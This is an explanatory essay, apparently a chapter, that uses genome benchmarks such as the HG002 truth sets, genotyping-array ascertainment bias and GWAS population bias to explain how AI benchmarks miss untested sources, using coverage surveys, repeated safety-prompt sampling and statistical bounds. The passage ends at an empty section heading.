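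The consortium checks its truth sets before release. For version 4.2.1, volunteers compared a near-final draft with 13 sets of calls and examined a random sample of the disagreements. The draft was right in 433 of 452 cases inside the old trusted regions and in 422 of 463 cases outside them. This is good evidence that most of the disagreements came from errors in the methods' calls. But when a set of calls contains the same error as the draft, the comparison shows no disagreement for the volunteers to examine. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Because they excluded regions that differ in structure from the reference, the benchmark "will not identify deficiencies in mapping-based approaches".

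One way to reduce this bias is to build the truth set with a technology that makes errors in different places. *Accuracy and efficiency of germline variant calling pipelines for human genome data* cites this advantage for a truth set that researchers had assembled entirely from long reads. The truth set's errors overlap less with those of the short-read methods it is used to score, though the long reads introduce some errors of their own.

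Hansen and colleagues describe a "circular dependency" that affects pangenomes. Developers built and tested them with benchmarks that depend on GRCh38 and similar incomplete references. A pangenome should help most in regions where people differ greatly from GRCh38, but the benchmarks tend to omit those regions. A developer might therefore underestimate the improvement, or fail to notice that the pangenome had made results worse in some of those regions. An AI benchmark could develop a similar fault if its makers used existing models to check the answer key, though this is an inference from the genetic case.

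### Genes that the reference duplicated by mistake

The consortium next studied some of the omitted regions that matter most in medicine. In *Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically-relevant autosomal genes*, Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022) identified 395 genes of which version 4.2.1 covered at most 90%. They used de novo assembly, in which a program joins reads by their overlapping ends without a reference. HG002's long reads gave a complete enough sequence for 273 of the genes, and the team aligned that sequence to the reference to list the variants.

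The new truth set was much harder. One leading long-read method found 99.5% of the insertions and deletions longer than 15 bases in version 4.2.1, but only 84.9% of those in the 273 genes.

Some of the worst errors arose because the GRCh38 reference itself contains false extra copies of several genes on chromosome 21, including *CBS*, *CRYAA* and *KCNE1*. Reads from the real gene may match the false copy just as well, so aligners place many of them there. Doctors may sequence *CBS* to confirm homocystinuria, an inherited disorder that can cause blood clots and intellectual disability.

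Wagner and colleagues replaced the false copies with the letter N, which stands for an unknown base, so every other position in the reference stayed the same. When they mapped the reads again, the recall of a standard short-read pipeline in the affected genes rose from 8% to 100%, and errors elsewhere did not increase. The reads had already contained the evidence, as they had for the pigs when Ros-Freixedes and colleagues changed the reference.

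Adding more donors to the reference would not have solved this problem. The extra copies are absent from the previous edition, GRCh37, and from the wider population, so HG002's DNA was ordinary and the reference was wrong. In gnomAD, a large public database, the version that uses GRCh37 has normal numbers of reads and variants in these genes, while the version that uses GRCh38 has very few.

The gene *KMT2C* has the opposite problem. HG002 has extra copies of parts of this gene that the reference lacks, so reads from those copies map to the gene itself. These reads caused 277 of the 386 false variants that one long-read method reported across the medical-gene benchmark. Adding sequence to the reference can give such reads somewhere else to map, but it can also cause real variants to be missed. When Wagner and colleagues added a standard set of extra sequences to GRCh37, 1,272 false variants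 disappeared, but the pipeline missed 78 real ones because some of the additions duplicated parts of existing genes.

### The complete genome of HG002

Hansen and colleagues used the sequence of HG002's 46 chromosomes as their benchmark instead of a list of differences from GRCh38, so a laboratory can compare its results directly with his DNA. They assembled the sequence from long reads, used reads from his parents to separate the two sets of chromosomes, and corrected it in three rounds. They detected no errors in 99.4% of the sequence. Most of the remainder is ribosomal DNA, which consists of hundreds of nearly identical copies of the same genes.

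The new benchmark contains 701.4 million bases from the numbered chromosomes that version 4.2.1 lacked, counting both copies of each chromosome, and another 216.8 million from the X and Y. Much of the added sequence is highly repetitive, but hundreds of millions of bases are not simple repeats. For example, the chromosome 16 that HG002 inherited from his mother has a copy of *DUSP22*, a gene linked to several cancers. GRCh38 has this gene only on chromosome 6, and earlier truth sets for HG002 left out the region around the extra copy.

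The two benchmarks also disagreed in places that both covered. Hansen and colleagues found 1,015 differences in segmental duplications and inspected 20 at random. Their inspection suggests that reference bias caused the differences and that the consortium should have excluded these sites from version 4.2.1.

Hansen and colleagues compared an older assembly of HG002's genome directly with the new sequence to see what a list of variants leaves out. They found 66,544 errors in the older assembly. Of these, 15,701 (24%) had no matching position in GRCh38, so nobody could score them against a list that uses GRCh38's coordinates. Another 20,338 (31%) had a matching position but lay outside the trusted regions. Only the remaining 30,505 (46%) were in places where a laboratory using the list would have looked.

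The list in this test was a newer draft that researchers had made from the complete genome, so its source was about as accurate as it could be. Scoring against the list still missed more than half of the errors, because it described the genome as differences from GRCh38 and covered only certain regions. Within those regions, the two scoring methods mostly agreed about where error rates were high and low.

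### A quality check that shared its data

The complete sequence also let Hansen and colleagues test Merqury, a program that estimates an assembly's accuracy without a truth set. Merqury cuts the assembly into short overlapping pieces, here 31 bases long, and looks for each one in a collection of reads. It treats any piece that appears in none of the reads as an error. It reports quality on the same logarithmic scale used for single bases, so ten points mean a tenfold difference in the error rate.

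Hansen and colleagues used a collection that combined reads from two companies, PacBio and Element. Three of the five assemblies they tested also relied on PacBio reads, and Merqury rated those three 7.9 to 11.7 points too high, which means it underestimated their error rates by a factor of about six to fifteen. If PacBio's machines tend to make a certain mistake, it can appear in both the assembly and the reads, and Merqury then counts it as correct sequence. Shared data is probably only part of the explanation, because Merqury also doesn't penalise an assembly for missing sequence.

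The other two assemblies included reads from a third company, Oxford Nanopore, and Merqury rated them 0.4 and 1.4 points too low. Hansen and colleagues think these assemblies contained real sequence that was scarce in the PacBio and Element reads, which would lead Merqury to count it as errors.

### Variant calling against assembly

Hansen and colleagues then asked how much of HG002's genome a laboratory could recover by calling variants. They called variants from PacBio reads with a leading method and wrote them into the reference to produce a reconstruction of his genome. They did this for GRCh38 and for the complete reference T2T-CHM13, and compared both with the best existing assembly:

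| Method | Share of HG002's genome covered | Quality score | Average bases per error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variants written into GRCh38 | 92.9–93.8% | 37–40 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Variants written into T2T-CHM13 | 95.7–97.8% | 35–39 | 3,000–8,000 |
| De novo assembly (Oxford Nanopore, 2024) | 99.94% | 51 | 126,000 |

The ranges reflect how strictly the researchers filtered uncertain calls. T2T-CHM13 improved coverage but not average accuracy, partly because it added repetitive regions where calling is difficult. The assembly had fewer than a tenth as many errors per base as either reconstruction. Some of its advantage may come from better data, however, since it used Oxford Nanopore reads and the reconstructions used PacBio reads. A fairer test of the two approaches would use the same reads for both.

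Hansen and colleagues expect the older kind of benchmark to remain necessary for now because clinics still report lists of variants. *Ensilication preserves high-molecular weight native DNA for clinical long-read sequencing*, from June 2026, still scores variant calls against version 4.2.1 inside that version's trusted regions, but it also uses the medical-gene benchmark for HG002.

### More of the genome, fewer people

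Hansen and colleagues used only sequencing reads that other projects had already released. By then, the missing regions were being lost in matching, and better analysis could recover them. When the first truth sets were made, however, the short reads available could not have resolved many of these regions with any analysis.

The new benchmark still depends on what current technology can confirm. Hansen and colleagues call this a "bootstrapping problem" because a newly resolved region is hard to check if most sequencing methods fail there. They excluded the 0.65% of the genome that they could not verify. Like the gaps in earlier truth sets, this portion is concentrated in repetitive DNA. The comparison software also has to align a laboratory's sequence to HG002's, so the choice of aligner could still influence the results, although a brief test with a second aligner gave similar figures.

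A larger limit is that the complete-genome benchmark describes only one man, HG002. It tests more of the genome than version 4.2.1 did, but that version covered seven people and so included more human variation. HG002 has no copy of *HLA-DRB5*, an immune gene that only some people have, so a method could misread every variant in that gene and still get a perfect score on his genome. Improving his sequence won't fix this, because the gap comes from sampling one person.

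Developers may also tune their methods to HG002. In the 2020 competition, his truth set was public, while his parents' new truth sets stayed hidden until all entries had been submitted. Olson and colleagues divided each method's error rate on the parents by its error rate on HG002. For methods that used only short reads, the median ratio was 1.06, which suggests little tuning. Ratios were generally higher for machine-learning methods that used PacBio reads or several technologies, including some of the best performers. Differences in the data could explain part of the gap, but the parents were also an easy test, because between them they carry every variant HG002 inherited.

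The seven people are of European, Ashkenazi Jewish or Han Chinese ancestry, so researchers cannot use the truth sets to check directly for the lower mapping accuracy that Chen and colleagues found in simulated reads from people of African ancestry. NIST plans to add more diverse samples.

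## What test results can say about sources never sampled

An AI test set can't reveal failures on a source it omits, just as tests on HG002 can't reveal errors in *HLA-DRB5*, a gene the donor lacks. The resulting error in the estimated failure rate depends on how much real use comes from the missing source and how often the model fails there.

### The missing term

Suppose people use an AI model on tasks from several sources. Source *i* accounts for a share *wᵢ* of all use, and the model fails on a fraction *rᵢ* of the tasks from that source. The overall failure rate is

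R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

A test set's makers estimate each *r* from the items they have. If the mix of sources in the test differs from the mix in real use, they can correct for that by weighting the items. When a source supplies 5% of the items but 20% of real use, each of its items should count four times. A source with no items can't be weighted, so its term drops out of the sum. Anyone who then reads the test score as the overall failure rate is assuming that the model fails on the missing source about as often as on the others.

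If a model answers 1,000 items from source A without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of A's tasks. A model with a true failure rate of *p* on A would get this result with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%.

Suppose the other 20% of real use comes from source B, where the model fails on 30% of tasks. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, which is about twenty times the limit the testers found for A.

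The testers have no data on B, so they don't know about the 30%. As far as they can tell, the model might fail on none of B's tasks or all of them, and the overall failure rate could be anything from 0 to about 20%. Testing another 9,000 items from A, again with no failures, would lower the upper limit on A's failure rate to 0.03% but leave the top of the overall range at about 20%. If they tested just 59 items from B and saw no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 5% of B's tasks, which would bring the top of the overall range down to a little over 1%. If the model fails on 30% of B's tasks, ten items from B would probably include a failure, because the chance of seeing none is under 3%.

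These figures depend on testers drawing items at random from each source and knowing how much of real use comes from B. Developers may not know B's share, or even that people use the model for B's tasks.

### Too few items or too few sources

When a test set has too few items, its score varies by chance, and adding items from the same sources will steady it. But if the set has too few sources, even a very steady score may be far from the failure rate in real use.

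A small test can easily miss a model's occasional failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful answer the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark that covers risks named in regulations and policies. With three answers per prompt and the randomness setting at zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Sampling more answers revealed failures on some of those prompts, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 answers.

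Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, then ran all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts on two small open models. They collected five answers to each prompt, followed by a separate set of 150:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
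| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate how often each model gave unsafe answers overall, but not to find every prompt that could produce one. If a prompt has a 2% chance of an unsafe answer each time, five answers will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 150 will miss it 5% of the time. A few answers per prompt therefore underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but the steady overall rates count against Broadwater's earlier conclusion that they systematically underestimate how often failures occur.

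Some of the additional prompts may reflect mistakes by the AI model that judged the answers. One of the researchers scored 200 answers by hand and found that about a fifth of those the judge had called failures were acceptable. With 150 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 78% chance of flagging a prompt at least once, even if every answer to it is safe.

Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to predict which prompts with no failures in the first five answers would fail later. The top-ranked tenth of these prompts contained 25.4% of the later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Testers could use such a ranking to decide which prompts to repeat. But the researchers trained and tested the program only on AIR-BENCH prompts, and they caution that the results don't show it would work in a new domain. Repeating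 a benchmark's prompts also produces no answers to the types of request it omits.

Testers can also estimate how much variety they have yet to find in the sources they have sampled. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose testers sort 1,000 items into kinds and find 30 kinds with only one item each. The estimated chance that the next item will be of a new kind is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

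We can see why by setting aside each of the 1,000 items in turn and checking whether the other 999 include another of the same kind. For 30 items they don't, because each is the only one of its kind, so it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

The Good-Turing estimate applies only if the next item comes from the same sources, in the same proportions, as the items already tested. If all 1,000 items came from Python projects, about 3% of further Python tasks should be of a new kind. Every Java task might be of a new kind, and testers could not learn this from the Python items. An estimate near zero may therefore mean only that testers have seen nearly every kind of task in a narrow source.

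### When the new source has no answer key

Developers sometimes have tasks from a new source but no correct answers to them. For example, a hospital may hold thousands of scans that no specialist has labelled. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what unlabelled data can show about a classifier's errors in a new source. Their result covers classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether a product review is positive or negative. In simplified notation, it sets an upper limit on the error rate in B:

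error on B ≤ error on A + D/2 + c + λ

c = 4 × √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

The error on A is the ordinary test result, which testers can estimate from A's items and their answers. It is the only one of the four terms they can estimate without data from B.

The divergence, D, measures how much the two sources differ for classifiers of the kind in use. Any two such classifiers disagree with each other at some rate on inputs from A and at some rate on inputs from B. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. Testers need inputs from B to estimate D, but not the correct answers.

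The term *c* allows for the chance that the samples of inputs are unrepresentative. Here *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs from each source, δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. More inputs make *c* smaller, but they have to come from both sources.

λ is the lowest sum of error rates on A and B that any single classifier can achieve. If no classifier works well on both sources, λ is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that testers usually need labelled data from B to estimate λ. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of this data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from A.

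An extreme example shows why λ matters. Suppose a program receives only the dates 03/04/2026 and 04/03/2026, equally often, and must decide whether each falls in March. American users (source A) mean March 4 and April 3, respectively, while British users (source B) mean the reverse. The inputs from the two sources are identical, so D is zero and comparing the inputs would give no reason to expect trouble. Yet a program with no errors on A gets every date from B wrong, and λ is 1.

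Even with data from B, the limit is often too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, with at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. Their classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601. With those numbers, *c* is about 9 at 95% confidence, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting *c* below 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each source.

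The researchers had too little data for a meaningful limit, so they tested whether the divergence could at least show which sources were most alike. They estimated the divergence roughly by training a classifier to tell which type of product a review was about, and they assumed that λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for all products. Classifiers trained on reviews of the products most unlike clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. A rough measure of divergence could therefore help developers decide which new source to test first, but it can't show that a source is safe to skip.

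*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that estimating accuracy in a new source from its inputs alone requires an assumption about how that source differs. One common assumption is that the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer to each input has not. Another is that the mix of right answers has changed but the kinds of inputs that go with each answer have not. No single method works under both assumptions. Any estimate made without correct answers from B therefore depends on an assumption that testers cannot fully check.

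### Sites chosen in a few populations

The closest genetic counterpart to a benchmark with missing sources is the genotyping array, a chip that measures a fixed set of sites where people are known to differ. Arrays are popular because they are cheap. *A blended genome and exome sequencing method captures genetic variation* (Boltz, Chu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an array at $65 a sample, compared with $350 for sequencing a whole genome.

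The designers of a genotyping chip first sequence a small group of people, called the discovery panel, and choose sites that vary within it. Laboratories then use the chip to measure those sites in other people. If a site varies only in people outside the panel, the designers will not know to include it, so the chip will miss that variation. This is a form of ascertainment bias.

Manufacturers rarely publish exactly how they chose their sites, so Quinto-Cortés, Woerner and colleagues estimated the makeup of one human array's discovery panel in *Modeling SNP array ascertainment with Approximate Bayesian Computation for demographic inference* (2018). They simulated three populations and the choice of sites a million times, varying the panel's size, and looked for the simulations that best matched real data. The best match was a panel of about 4 copies of each chromosome from Yoruba people in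 West Africa, 18 from people of European ancestry and 17 from Han Chinese people. Each person has two copies, so the Yoruba share amounts to about two people. The estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 5 to 20 for the European copies.

If those numbers are roughly right, the array's designers were much more likely to miss African variants. A variant carried by 10% of a population's chromosomes has a 15% chance of being absent from 18 sampled copies, but a 66% chance of being absent from four. The best match also required the rarer allele to make up at least 9.4% of the panel, so a variant found only among the Yoruba would have had to be on all four copies to qualify.

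Geibel, Reimer and colleagues (2021), in *How array design creates SNP ascertainment bias*, tested each stage of array design on chickens. They had sequence data from 46 populations, including commercial lines, local breeds and wild birds, so they could check the chosen sites against a much fuller record. They used a computer to repeat the steps by which a real chicken array had been designed:

| Step | Sites remaining |
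|---|---:|
| All variable sites in the sequence data | 28.5 million |
| Keep sites that vary enough in 8 discovery populations | 10.9 million |
| Remove sites too close to other variants for the chip to measure | 8.8 million |
| Space the sites out, favouring those that vary in many discovery populations | 2.1 million |
| Keep sites that vary in at least 8 of 19 further populations | 1.7 million |
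| Thin them to fit the chip | 580,000 |

The researchers then used the surviving sites to estimate each population's genetic diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a site differ. After the first selection step, the estimates were 86% too high in the discovery populations and 64% too high in populations that played no part in the design. All the estimates were too high because designers choose sites that vary, and the error was larger in the populations where they had looked for variation. After the later steps, the estimates were about 130% too high in both groups. With the real array's sites, however, they were 105% too high in the discovery populations and 83% too high in the others.

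The error was the opposite for the green jungle fowl, a different species, whose diversity the redesigned array understated by about 84%. Most sites that vary among chickens don't vary in this bird, and the array doesn't include the sites that vary only in it.

In a second study, *How imputation can mitigate SNP ascertainment Bias* (2021), the same team tried to correct array data from 74 chicken populations. Imputation fills in unmeasured sites using fully sequenced individuals that match at the measured ones. Before imputation, a given difference in diversity between two populations appeared 1.94 times as large in the array data as in the sequence data. Imputation with one sequenced bird from each population reduced that figure to 1.26. Adding 24 more birds from the commercial lines raised it to 1.44. Those lines were already represented, and the extra birds biased the results towards them.

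Imputation also leaves large gaps in human data. Boltz and colleagues compared an array with deep sequencing in 79 people from African populations. Even after imputation, the array data included only 66.1% of the common variants in protein-coding DNA and 27.6% of the rare ones. Their method, which reads the coding parts of the genome thoroughly and the rest lightly, found more than 94% of both.

An array can miss most of a population's variants because it covers too few sites, even if its designers looked at enough populations. *The peruvian genome project* (Guio, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) found that an array designed around European genetic variation captured 11.0% of the variants that sequencing revealed in Native American people in Peru. But the array data covered 2.0 million sites and sequencing had found 12.9 million variants, so no array of that size could have captured more than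 16%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the small number of sites. The effect of which sites were chosen can be seen more clearly in the kinds of variants the array missed, because it under-represented rare variants and over-represented common ones.

### Distorted estimates of disease risk

The results of genetic studies of disease depend on who takes part as well as on which sites are measured. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare people with and without a disease to look for alleles that are more common among those who have it. They can then score a new patient's risk by counting these alleles. As of 2016, 81% of the people in such studies were of European ancestry.

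*Genetic disease risks can be misestimated across global populations* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2018) examined 3,036 sites that earlier studies had linked to disease. The risk allele at each site is either ancestral, meaning humans share it with other primates, or derived, meaning it arose later by mutation. On average, ancestral risk alleles were 9.5 percentage points more common in African populations than elsewhere, and derived risk alleles were 5.4 points less common.

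Selective discovery could produce this pattern even if the true risks were the same everywhere. Studies detect an allele most easily when it is neither very common nor very rare among the participants. Ancestral alleles tend to be common, but chance made some of them rarer outside Africa when populations there were small. A European study is more likely to find an ancestral risk allele that has become rarer in Europe but may still be very common in Africa. African patients then appear to carry more risk. For derived risk alleles, the same process makes African patients appear to carry less.

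The researchers tested this explanation by simulating studies in which the true risks did not differ between populations. With 3,500 European patients and 3,500 European controls genotyped at the sites on a common array, ancestral risk alleles appeared 10.7 points more common in Africa than in Europe, and derived ones 8.0 points less common. With whole-genome sequencing instead, the gaps were still 9.7 and 7.2 points. Sequencing removed only about a tenth of the distortion, so most of it came from the choice of participants.

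Larger European studies narrowed the gaps, but notable ones remained even with hundreds of thousands of participants. An equal mix of people from five continental groups also left some bias. Simulated studies of African participants produced risk alleles with similar frequencies everywhere. By analogy, if AI test sources differ in the same way, developers' choice of sources could matter as much as the number of sources.

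Kim and colleagues tried to correct African patients' scores by subtracting the average distortion. The gap between scores for African and other populations shrank in four of seven disease categories, hardly changed for cardiovascular disease and grew in the other two. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate scores, because real risks may differ between populations. They recommend checking the scores against actual cases of disease in diverse populations, which amounts to collecting the correct answers from the new source.

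### Unmeasured sites and misplaced reads

The green jungle fowl's data was affected by matching loss as well as sampling loss. Geibel and colleagues mapped its reads to a chicken reference, which they fitted less well than chicken reads did. The average mapping quality was 19, meaning about a 1.3% chance that a read was in the wrong place, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the other populations. Some of the bird's own variants were therefore probably missing from the sequence data too, so the array may have understated its diversity by even more than the study found.

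A laboratory could recover some of those variants by mapping the same reads to a green jungle fowl reference. It could not do the same with the array data, because the chip did not measure the missing sites. Imputation could fill in some of those sites, but only if someone had sequenced other green jungle fowl.

A benchmark with no items from some source is more like the array than like the misplaced reads. However, a laboratory that uses an array on a new population at least collects some data there, which may show a warning sign such as thousands of sites that don't vary. Developers who apply a benchmark score to a new source collect no data from it, so they get no such warning.

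## Surveys of what AI benchmarks contain

Before collecting new data, developers can look for missing sources by counting what existing benchmarks contain. Some researchers count the languages, institutions or software projects that items come from. Others count topics or estimate how many separate abilities a set of scores reflects.

### Where the items come from

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. Narrow scope is one of nine kinds of complaint. According to the publications it reviews, most benchmarks test text, few test images, audio or video, and safety tests are almost entirely in English. A 2021 study found that researchers at a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant benchmarks. A 2023 study compared clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners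 said they needed from AI, and found none for the tasks they requested most urgently.

The review is a better guide to which faults critics have noticed than to how common each fault is. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critique and followed citations to and from it. They generally left out papers that introduce new benchmarks. They could easily have missed a weakness that nobody in that citation network had written about.

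*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets in 219 languages. Indo-European languages make up 38% of the total, and Oceania and South America have little or no representation. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 types of task, such as translation, mathematics and coding, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three. Safety tests are rare in any language and almost absent in the less-resourced ones.

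Many languages depend on a single dataset, so nobody can check a result against a second dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues report the share of such languages as 36%, but also as 48 out of 219, which is 22%.

They also counted each pairing of a dataset with a language. Of these pairings, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted. A translated test resembles a genotyping array used on a new population, though this comparison is an inference. The test is given to speakers of many languages, but people working in English chose the questions.

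*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting that 61.4% of the benchmarks in its collection from 2021 to 2024 are not translations. But the two figures measure different things. For example, if six benchmarks are written in one language each and four are translated from English into 20 languages each, then 60% of the benchmarks are untranslated, but 80 of the 86 pairings of benchmark and language (93%) are translations. The collections also differ, so both figures could be right.

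The origins and education of the people who write and label benchmark items are harder to survey, because only eight of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined report anything about either.

The number of sources may also be a poor measure of their variety. SWE-bench's 12 Python projects include Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for drawing charts) and pytest (for testing code). Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* that none of the 12 is a compiler or a security project. Adding another 12 website tools would double the number of projects without adding either kind.

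### A list of concepts taken from a model

Bohacek and colleagues looked for such gaps automatically, using a list of concepts drawn from inside a language model. The model represents each word or part of a word as a long series of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild those activations from a much larger set of features, with a penalty for using many at once, so each piece of text activates only a few. Another language model then writes a short label for each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The researchers treat each feature as a concept, and their main list, for Llama 3.1 8B, has about 65,000.

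They ran the questions from ten benchmarks through the model. For each question, they averaged a concept's activation over the words, so that long questions would not count for more. They then added up the averages for the whole benchmark and compared the total with that of other concepts:

coverage of a concept = its total activation ÷ the mean total activation of all concepts

A concept with a coverage of 2 is twice as prominent in the benchmark as the average concept. The researchers took the mean of each concept's coverage across the ten benchmarks and called a concept missing if that mean was close to zero.

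Every benchmark except Vectara, a test of factual accuracy, missed at least 30% of the concepts. Only 314 concepts, at most 1% of the list, were missing from all ten benchmarks, so most concepts missing from one benchmark appeared in another.

A mathematics test doesn't need to cover football, so the 30% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers had an AI model judge which concepts could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. For Llama's list, the relevant share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. Even the benchmark with the largest share could therefore miss almost two thirds of the list without missing a relevant concept.

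Specific gaps are more informative, especially those the researchers checked. The method suggested that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, barely covered two combinations of historical topics. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. In SWE-bench, "compilation" and "computer security" were among the least covered concepts, which is consistent with the projects the benchmark draws from.

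Other gaps look false. When the researchers used a list of concepts from a DeepSeek model, the concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of them are mathematics tests. The feature behind that concept may have been mislabeled, or it may respond to something narrower than its label suggests.

Some of the 314 missing concepts concern an assistant's own behaviour, such as explaining why it needs more information. These concepts would appear mostly in a model's replies, but the researchers measured activations on the questions. That is probably only part of the reason they are missing. The researchers included replies when they analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and a concept about rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered.

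The list can also miss gaps. If the model has no feature for an idea, the method can't detect that a benchmark omits it, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. Yet a model may be especially likely to fail on ideas it represents poorly or not at all. Measuring a truth set's coverage against GRCh38 has the same weakness, because sequence that GRCh38 lacks isn't counted as missing from the truth set.

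The coverage scores barely changed in 100 trials that each removed a random fifth of the questions. The scores therefore depend little on chance differences in which questions were included, but every trial used the same list of concepts and the same ten benchmarks.

### How many directions the scores vary in

Researchers can also look for overlap in benchmark scores. If the models that do well on one benchmark always do well on another, the second benchmark adds little to the ranking. The participation ratio summarises this overlap for a whole set of benchmarks.

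The calculation starts from a table of correlations, which show how closely each pair of scores rises and falls together across models. A correlation of 1 means that they move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with three tests:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Translation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Geometry | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
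| Translation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Such a table has as many eigenvalues, written λ, as there are tests. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. The participation ratio is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.9 (algebra and geometry rising together), 1 (translation) and 0.1 (algebra and geometry moving apart). The ratio is 3² / (3.61 + 1 + 0.01), or 1.95, so the three tests behave like about two uncorrelated tests. The ratio would be 1.15 if all three pairs had a correlation of 0.9, and 3 if none were correlated.

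Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated the ratio for three sets of public scores:

| Scores | Number of benchmarks or tasks | Ratio, all models | Ratio, top half of models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| The same six and six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

Among stronger models, the scores vary in roughly three to five directions. The LiveBench figure is the least reliable because its top half contains only 19 models, and Wang suspects that the small sample inflated it. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks gave 5.71 for the top half, although averages replaced many missing scores.

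The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. Across all models, large ones beat small ones on nearly everything, which makes scores on different benchmarks correlate. Leaving out the weaker half of the models removes much of that shared variation. For example, *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

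### A limit with strong assumptions

Wang also derives a limit on how much two models' abilities could differ while their scores stayed nearly the same:

largest difference ≤ ε + C × R × m^(−1/(d − 1))

Here ε is how closely the scores agree, m is the number of benchmarks, d is the participation ratio, R is the distance of the most unusual model from the average, and C is a factor that depends mainly on d. Halving the second part of the limit takes about four times as many benchmarks when d is 3, and about 16 times as many when d is 5. The limit covers only the directions that the benchmarks already measure. In any other direction, two models could differ by as much as 2R.

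To get this result, Wang treats a model's abilities as a solid shape with no dents, in a space with one dimension for each ability. Each benchmark measures the shape's width in one direction. Wang also assumes that scores rise with ability, without sudden jumps and in nearly a straight line over the range of models compared. In existing scores, Wang found that the straight-line assumption held fairly well, though less well among the stronger models. Existing scores can't show whether it also holds for unmeasured abilities.

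The limit is also too loose to use. For the top half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang calculates a limit of 21.2 standardised units. The two best models are only 0.17 apart, so Wang concludes that the ranking is indeterminate. But R is only 5.05, so the theory already implies that no two models can differ by more than 10.1. A limit of 21.2 therefore excludes nothing, like the limit of about 9 that Ben-David and colleagues' formula gave for an error rate.

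Wang gives conflicting accounts of how often unmeasured abilities would reverse the order of the top two models. In the main text, Wang puts the chance at 38% to 49% and treats rankings as most reliable when abilities are spread evenly over all directions. In the appendix's simulations, however, an even spread produced the most reversals (78%), and putting all the variation in one direction produced none.

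### When the benchmarks are split in half

Wang also ran a simpler test that doesn't need these assumptions. Wang took the 148 stronger models with scores on all 12 benchmarks, randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups of six and ranked the models on each group. Over 500 trials, the top model changed between the two groups 92% of the time, and an average of 2.83 of the top five models changed.

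The top two models were only 0.072 standardised units apart on all 12 benchmarks, so even a small change in the tests could change which model came first. The two rankings still shared an average of 2.17 of their top five models, whereas two unrelated rankings of 148 models would share about 0.17. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters much more for which model comes first than for which models are near the top.

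### Overlapping tests or related abilities

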